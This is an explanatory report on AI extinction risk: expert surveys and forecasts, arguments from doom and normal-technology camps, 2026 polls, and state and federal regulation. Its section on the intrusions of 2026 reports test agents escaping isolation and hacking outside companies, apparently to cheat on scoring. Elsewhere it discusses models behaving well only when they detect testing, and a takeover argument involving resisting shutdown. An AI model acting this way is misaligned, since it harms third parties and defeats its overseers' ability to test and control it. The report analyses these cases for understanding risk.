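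The team analysed 4,260 responses, which came from about 4 per cent of the people it had invited. Its reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. Members of the team sorted the answers by hand, and their categories affect the headline figure of 3 per cent. Another 4 per cent worried about alignment and control and 1 per cent about disempowerment, which many people would count as part of the same fear. Together, the three categories cover at most 8 per cent, since one answer could go into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes that the 3 per cent figure was similar in universities and in industry.

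The two surveys are compatible. O'Donovan and colleagues measured which risks researchers worry about most, while AI Impacts asked for probability estimates. A researcher who worries most about fake news can still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues think, with some justification, that forecasts like AI Impacts' hide how uncertain researchers are, but a government deciding how much to spend on protection needs an estimate of the probability, and a ranking of worries can't provide one.

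The two surveys also agree on much. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. While 34 per cent preferred faster progress and 34 per cent slower, 72 per cent wanted more safety research, so taking the danger seriously does not always mean wanting to slow down.

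### Forecasters and their disagreement

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, its name for the people with the best records of accurate prediction, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The gap remained after months of exchanging arguments.

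To find out why, the institute brought together 22 people from the two ends of the debate for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best candidate was a finding, by the testing group METR or a similar body, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Learning whether this was true would have closed only about 5 per cent of the gap on average.

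Both groups, however, thought a terrible outcome quite likely within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly such an outcome could come and whether people will have time to notice and correct problems.

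Ignorance of the arguments may explain some of the disagreement among AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. But ignorance cannot explain all of the disagreement, since the researchers in Grace's survey who had thought least about the subject were no less worried than the rest. Where researchers work seems to matter too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but that academics doubted explosive growth more than frontier company staff did. Company staff see the newest models first, but their shares, colleagues and sense of mission may also make those models seem more important to them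 than they are.

Nobody can have a track record of predicting extinction, but there are records for nearer events, and they give reason for modesty. In 2016 AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2061, and by 2024 their successors had brought the date forward by 19 years. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel began forecasting the length of software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of between three and four hours, measured by how long a human expert would need. Such forecasts can soon be checked to see who understands the pace of progress, but someone who is right about that may still be wrong about whether people can control the result.

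The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first presented this as a 23 per cent probability of the scenario itself, and the institute corrected it after criticism.

### Insiders' estimates

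Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Several insiders published their own estimates of the risk around that time. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was among the first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The figures for Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Neel Nanda's comes from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the professors' answers to a Swedish newspaper's questionnaire.

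| Who | Estimate | By when | What the figure covers or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within a decade | Extinction |
| Hinton | 10% | Possibly within a decade | Extinction |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | No date given | Extinction |
| Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No date given | Extinction |
| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers | 60–80% | Before 2050 | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control |
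| Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years | No regulation and no coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these figures would be misleading because they answer different questions. They also come from people who were willing to give estimates. Palisade Research, the non-profit that interviewed Irving and Nanda, found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented. The Swedish questionnaire went to 50 experts, and others among them called the risk low or refused to guess.

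The other estimates are harder to interpret than Williams's conditional one, because most people who estimate the risk don't say what response they expect from governments and companies. Someone may give a low figure because she expects strict laws to arrive in time. As one of Hanania's readers points out, it would then be a mistake to use that figure to argue against those laws. Estimates of the risk with no further response would be more useful for judging whether the present response is too weak, but few surveys collect them.

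### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think almost everyone's estimate is too low. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it reliably steers towards it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust its weights until it does well in training, and nobody can yet read off from the weights what it will pursue.
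2. A system that does well in training may pursue something else once its situation changes. Natural selection favoured humans who had children, and humans invented contraception.
3. A superintelligence with aims of its own could use the energy and materials that people depend on. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival.
4. It would win such a conflict, because it would be better than people at planning, persuasion and technology.
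5. People would not get a second attempt. Methods that they had tested on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system able to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and they want an international ban.

The best reply is that imperfect goals need not be deadly. Unlike natural selection, developers can test a model, look inside it to some extent and train it again. They also train models on an enormous amount of human writing about what people value. A system's goals might differ from its developer's in many ways and still include leaving people alive. If abilities grow gradually, there should also be many failures along the way, in systems that people can still switch off.

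Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a capable model may behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. This is a problem for anyone who relies on good behaviour in tests. But it also makes their theory hard to check, because good behaviour would then be very weak evidence against it, while bad behaviour would still support it.

Their confidence is harder to defend than their concern. If each of the five steps is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 59 per cent likely. They would object that survival, not extinction, requires many things to go right, because any one of several failures would kill everyone. That may be true, but it needs an argument about how hard alignment is, and alignment researchers disagree about that. The five-step argument gives a good reason to reject an estimate of one in a million, but it doesn't establish an estimate of 95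 per cent.

### The case for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people will shape AI and stay in control of it, as people did with electricity and the internet, so a normal technology can still be important.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people using those products. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies have strong reasons to go slowly.

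They also argue that ability is different from power. A highly capable system can do little harm without access to money, machines or other people's computers, and people decide how much access it gets. People can also monitor the system, limit its permissions and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other unreliable equipment. None of these measures requires solving alignment. Defences against misuse should mostly be placed at the targets of attacks, for example in the software that filters fraudulent email, because a model often lacks the information to determine what its output is for.

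If all this is right, society will have time to find and fix problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose drastic controls on who may build AI because these would concentrate power in a few hands. O'Donovan and colleagues read their survey as a sign that most researchers share this view of AI. The survey is evidence of what researchers think, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

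The best reply is that slow adoption gives little protection against a danger that starts inside the developer. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new model, but the company that trained it can use it for AI research the same day. If recursive self-improvement is possible, AI abilities could rise very far before the rest of the economy adopted anything. Ordinary safeguards also work only if someone installs them properly, and a developer in a hurry may fail to do so.

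Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI research has bottlenecks of its own, such as the time and computing power that experiments take. Some programs already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that such results don't by themselves prove that general intelligence will accelerate without human help. Whether it will is now the most important factual dispute between the two sides, because settling it would show whether society is likely to have the time that Narayanan and Kapoor count on.

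### How far the intrusions of 2026 should move an estimate

New evidence should change an estimate of the risk depending on how much more likely that evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If an event is twice as likely when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, her odds should become 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent. If the event is equally likely either way, her estimate should not change, even if the event is alarming.

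In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers did not know at the time, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. OpenAI later invited the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. They mostly seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

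Other developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to a July 2026 report by Anadolu Agency. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems. The incidents harmed companies and their computers, but none is known to have injured anyone.

Since July, nobody can reasonably doubt any longer that a model would attack an outsider without being told to, so any estimate that depended on that doubt should rise. People who trusted developers to notice what their own models were doing should change their minds most, because the staff running the test did not notice hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack. The chance of a serious accident with AI agents in the next few years looks clearly higher than it did in 2025.

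The incidents are weaker evidence about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that training to do well in tests produced agents that broke into a company to cheat on one, which is the kind of unintended goal they predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to weak isolation and badly configured tests, which are familiar security failures with familiar remedies. Both theories predicted something of this sort, so the break-in doesn't favour either by much. The agents were also trying to score well on a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to escape human control permanently. A moderate rise in the estimated risk, perhaps like the one from 5 to 9.5 per cent, is easier to justify than a jump to near-certainty. Even that rise would be too large for somebody who already expected such incidents.

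Evidence that people can contain failures like these should lower an estimate of the risk. OpenAI found out what had happened, outsiders examined it, and companies paused some of their work. But finding a failure afterward would be much less reassuring if the system could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed.

### Faster research and louder alarm

METR's report of 5 November is more directly relevant to the dispute about speed. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. They measured the improvement by scores on well-specified tests. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said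 the data was proprietary and could help competitors.

The finding is a reason to expect shorter timelines and a higher chance of recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't check it, so they should change their views less than METR's staff have. Progress on tests may also overstate progress on research that has no clear score. A single doubling of the pace is compatible with both theories, since a normal technology can speed up its own development for a while, as computers did by helping engineers design better computers. A series of further doublings, each faster than the last, would be very hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

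Prominent safety researchers have become much more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two months later, speaking for himself, he thought there was a reasonable chance of mass deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones calls such short timelines an outlier and reports that most people in the field still expect extreme dangers to be years away.

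These statements deserve some weight, because the people making them may know things that aren't public. But they belong to a small circle and are reacting to the same reports and incidents, so their warnings count for far less than the same number of independent ones. Researchers outside the circle have more mixed views. Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. A quarter thought that self-improving AI already existed, so the respondents can't all have meant the same thing by the term.

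### The biology trial

The most reassuring experiment concerns misuse. Many people fear that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons, and NDTV reports that Anthropic and Google have both disclosed attempts to use their models for this purpose. These attempts don't show whether the models make success more likely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience harmless tasks that resemble steps in work with viruses. One group, chosen at random, could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

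Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent). The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

On those numbers, the result is about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as it is if AI doubled a novice's chance of success. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a doubling at a little under 30 per cent. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots had already turned amateurs into capable virologists by mid-2025. Most participants failed with or without AI, which suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle.

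The trial provides little evidence about later models. It tested models that are now more than a year old, and nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with the models of 2026. It also didn't include trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked and might gain more from good advice. The result therefore justifies a lower estimate of the danger from amateurs using 2025 chatbots, but only a slightly lower one for amateurs using newer models. It doesn't justify changing estimates of the risk of loss of control, which the trial did not test.

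## How the public sees the risk

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The answers about speed are more informative, because hardly anyone would argue against human control and respondents give up nothing by supporting it.

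An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked 2,545 adults about particular dangers and benefits of AI from 9 to 13 October. The figures below come from ABC's report, which The Pulse of NH reposted as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The margin of error is 2 points for the whole sample and 2.8 points for several questions that went to only half of it.

| What people expect from the growth of AI | Share of adults (%) |
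|---|---|
| High risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 |
| High risk of many jobs disappearing | 65 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 54 |
| High risk of human extinction | 33 |
| Big chance of everyday tasks becoming easier | 34 |
| Big chance of US dominance in AI technology | 30 |
| Big chance of people becoming more productive | 20 |
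| Big chance of many new jobs | 13 |

The low expectations at the bottom of the table help explain why so many people want AI to slow down, since people who expect little benefit from it don't think they would lose much by waiting.

### How much depends on the question

In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, only 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact and 11 per cent a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. Ipsos ran both polls within a month of each other, so most of the difference probably comes from the wording. Almost nobody was undecided in the ABC poll, so many of its 57 per cent must lean against AI without a firm opinion. Only 17 per cent of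 ABC's sample called AI "extremely" bad, and half said it was good for them personally.

People who want to slow AI down rarely want to stop it. CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few wanted to stop development completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent put safe and responsible development above staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent chose the reverse. Politicians who want to race or to slow down can therefore each cite a poll in which a majority agrees with them.

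The alarms of September 2026 seem to have changed few minds. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet the share who saw a negative impact from AI had risen only from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size. Attitudes had already begun to cool earlier in 2026, after improving for two years (Gallup, 2026). By the summer, 39 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 18 per cent expected a positive one, both unchanged since spring, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*.

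### The public compared with experts

AI experts are much more cheerful about the technology than everyone else. In surveys from the summer and autumn of 2024, 51 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of AI experts. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also asked about specific worries:

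| Extremely or very concerned about | Public (%) | AI experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminating jobs | 56 | 25 |
| Loss of human connection | 57 | 37 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| Bias | 55 | 55 |

The public is more worried than the experts only about jobs and human connection. If it were simply afraid of something it didn't understand, it should be more worried about all four. The experts aren't obviously right about jobs and human connection, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on labour markets or loneliness. Three-quarters of the experts also thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Their trust in companies varied with where they worked. Among university experts, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with only 39 per cent of those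 in private business.

Both the public and the experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, although 62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI well.

Americans do not seem more frightened of extinction from AI than AI researchers are. A third of Americans see a high risk, whereas about half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Most people would call a one-in-ten chance of dying a high risk. The comparison is rough, because ABC did not define "high" and the researchers' question covered more than extinction. Still, the fact that so many specialists share the public's fear is a reason not to dismiss it as hysterical.

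### Outside the United States

Worry about AI is common in Europe as well. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Forty-two per cent thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did.

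These figures pool all five countries, which hides any differences between them, and a campaigning organisation chose the questions. Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, gives a calmer picture. Trippenbach and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that over 60 per cent of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, although 84 per cent wanted them managed carefully. Europeans may feel safer because their labour laws protect them better. The two surveys also asked about different things, and someone can like AI at work while doubting that it will be good for humanity. Neither survey covers China or India.

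### How worry forms

The psychologist Paul Slovic summed up the classic research on fear of technology in "Perception of Risk" (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. The qualities tended to cluster into two groups, which can be called dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that people feel unable to control, that could cause a catastrophe, and that endanger people who don't benefit from them. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do damage.

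Dread mattered most in how the public judged risk. The more of it a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, American students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power most dangerous, while experts ranked it twentieth.

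AI has nearly all of these qualities, so Slovic's work predicts that people will fear it more than its record of harm would justify. One could check the public's fear of nuclear power against decades of accident statistics, but there are no such statistics for an AI catastrophe. Dread is also a reaction to features that matter, since nobody would be left to learn from a hazard that killed everyone at once. Slovic thought the public's view of risk included legitimate concerns that expert assessments left out.

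He also noticed that an accident can have effects far beyond the damage it does if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it did enormous harm to the nuclear industry. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's staff did not notice at the time, was also an accident that people took as a sign of worse to come, and it was reasonable to do so.

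Vivid cases also increase worry. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans hardly ever searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager named Adam Raine. Such a story may reveal a real fault in a product, but it can't show how often the fault leads to a death, and readers will tend to overestimate that.

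Other habits of mind reduce worry. People underestimate fast growth, for example. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after one year and 64 times as large after two. Someone who watched the first year and expected the same increase again would guess 15 times. Even educated people who know about this bias show it. The bias matters most for recursive self-improvement, where the whole argument is about growth that speeds up.

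Trippenbach and colleagues add that people find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives, and that they avoid thinking about death. The second claim has weaker support. It rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs, and a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known results.

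These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because the same person can easily worry too much about one danger from AI and too little about another. Vivid stories probably make people overestimate how often chatbots drive teenagers to suicide, while poor intuition for growth and a lack of precedents make it easy to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Unfamiliarity could raise or lower people's estimates, since they may fear a new thing or fail to imagine what it could do.

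### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its present harms, and others about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about bias or job losses, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

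This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry, so that one fear leaves less for another. But parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. A legislature could still neglect discrimination because it was busy with superintelligence, and an experiment on readers of headlines can't rule that out.

Trippenbach and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that extinction warnings don't move people enough. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall,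 though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

The method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages well. But it can't show whether the worst one is useless or just less effective than the others, and nobody in the test had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single odd one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The result for jobs has a further weakness, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political question, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

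The test also took place before the incidents and resignations of 2026. People who now have a real example of AI agents acting on their own might find warnings about loss of control less abstract.

### The technology-panic argument

A more careful sceptic than President Trump would point out that people have panicked about new technology many times before. In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. The psychologist Amy Orben begins with this example in "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics" (2020), and describes how such episodes tend to go:

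1. A new technology becomes popular, and adults start to worry about what it is doing to the young.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for evidence.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch, as if nobody had studied the previous technology, and take years to produce useful results.
4. By then everyone is worrying about something newer, and the cycle begins again.

The concern about children and chatbots fits this pattern well. It began with the young, it spread through upsetting stories, and politicians are demanding answers that researchers don't yet have. The rest of the worry about AI fits badly. In a typical panic, older people fear what younger people enjoy, but in the ABC poll 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Gallup also found that opinion had cooled most among young adults. AP-NORC had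 earlier found that young adults used AI more than older adults did, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain their worry. They may have more to lose, since many are looking for their first proper job. The alarm is also unusual because some of the people raising it make the technology.

The usual reply to the panic argument is that false alarms about radio are weak evidence about AI, because AI can do kinds of harm that radio could not, such as breaking into a company's computers. The list of past panics is also selective, because people call a fear a panic only after it has turned out to be wrong. It leaves out the early worries about asbestos and leaded petrol, which were right. It also can't include a fear that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

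This reply is mostly right. Harmless things have badly frightened people before, so public alarm by itself is poor evidence of danger. The 57 per cent who call AI bad for society should therefore not raise anybody's estimate of the risk. But that history is no reason to disregard other evidence, such as tests and incidents.

Orben was more concerned with how slowly research moves than with mocking past fears, and that concern applies fully to AI. The biology trial with novices, for example, covered only models that developers have since replaced. If studies keep coming out a model generation late, the public will keep forming its opinions without them.

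### How worry affected the vote

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the economy mattered far more to voters than AI. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy, and mattered more to Democratic voters (54 per cent) than to Republican ones (34 per cent). In an AP-NORC poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and twice as many wanted it to lower the cost of living.

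In exit polls, more than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and roughly nine in ten named the cost of living and government corruption (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, most chose the economy or the state of democracy. The same two issues came top in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Asking for a single issue leaves out voters' second and third choices, so AI's importance to voters lies somewhere between these two measures.

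Much of the anger about data centres also has little to do with dangerous models. Candidates who attacked data centres complained about electricity costs, land, water and the small number of jobs, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). CBS did find that people who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. But the Annenberg survey found that opposition to local data centres had risen sharply while opinions of AI stayed the same, so growing fear of AI can't have caused the rise. Rising bills are a more likely cause.

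The issue also may not have changed many votes. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both made data centres central to their campaigns and won, but they were Democrats in a year when the Republican president was very unpopular. Most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so the issue mattered little to most of them when they voted.

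The election supports Trippenbach and colleagues in one respect, because the AI issue that reached the campaign was concrete. People could see data centres from the road and notice their effect on electricity bills. But data centres were not among the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, and cancelling one does not make AI models safer.

It is reasonable for voters to put prices first. High prices hurt them every week, and those who fear AI may see no way to vote against it when neither party has a convincing plan. In the ABC poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI. Voters' priorities do, however, make it easy for politicians to do little about AI. Two-thirds of Americans say the federal government is not doing enough to regulate it, but very few of them are likely to vote a member of Congress out over the issue.

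## How governments have responded

Governments have issued many AI orders, accords and frameworks since the spring of 2026. These range from rules that every large developer must follow or be fined to measures that bind nobody, so their number is a poor measure of the response. It is more useful to ask which developers each one covers, what it requires of them, and what happens if they don't comply.

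| Measure | Who is covered | What they must do | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that put such models on the EU market | Document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy; for models with "systemic risk", also test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
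| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train; the strictest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and about risks from internal use | Fines of up to $1 million per violation for the large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Roughly the same large developers | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
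| Trump's June 2026 order and the August evaluation framework | Developers that volunteer | Give the government a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | No penalty in the order |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | No penalty in the accord |
| Super Intelligence Force's instruction, October 2026 | AI companies | Report and fix "rogue" behaviour by their models | Unclear; one official has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls |

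### Rules with penalties

The European rules carry by far the largest fines. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use that power. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, although the state could fine a company for several violations at once.

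Europe postponed part of the Act in 2026, but not this part. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay temporarily leaves people with less protection against unfair or faulty products, but hardly changes what frontier developers must do about cyberattacks or loss of control.

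California's law has been in force since January 2026. It lets each large developer write its own safety plan, but the attorney general can fine a developer that doesn't follow its plan. A developer can still weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

The law also defines serious incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if someone is killed or hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that California's law did not require it to report one of the most important AI incidents so far. Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state stop a release.

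In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress pre-empt "burdensome" state AI laws, but the proposal had not become law when CPO Magazine covered the June order. It would not create a new federal regulator to replace those laws, according to a machine-written summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that members of both parties have drafted a bill to suspend certain state AI laws temporarily.

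### Voluntary rules in Washington

Trump's June order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of hacking ability, according to the text on the White House website. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not be covered. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026) reports that Trump abandoned an earlier draft in May that would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30.

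Officials presented the detailed framework to the companies at the White House in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state of the art" and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either term. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A developer would also reportedly have to limit its own employees' access to a model while officials reviewed it, which is stricter than anything in the state laws. That could restrict internal deployment, but only at companies that volunteer.

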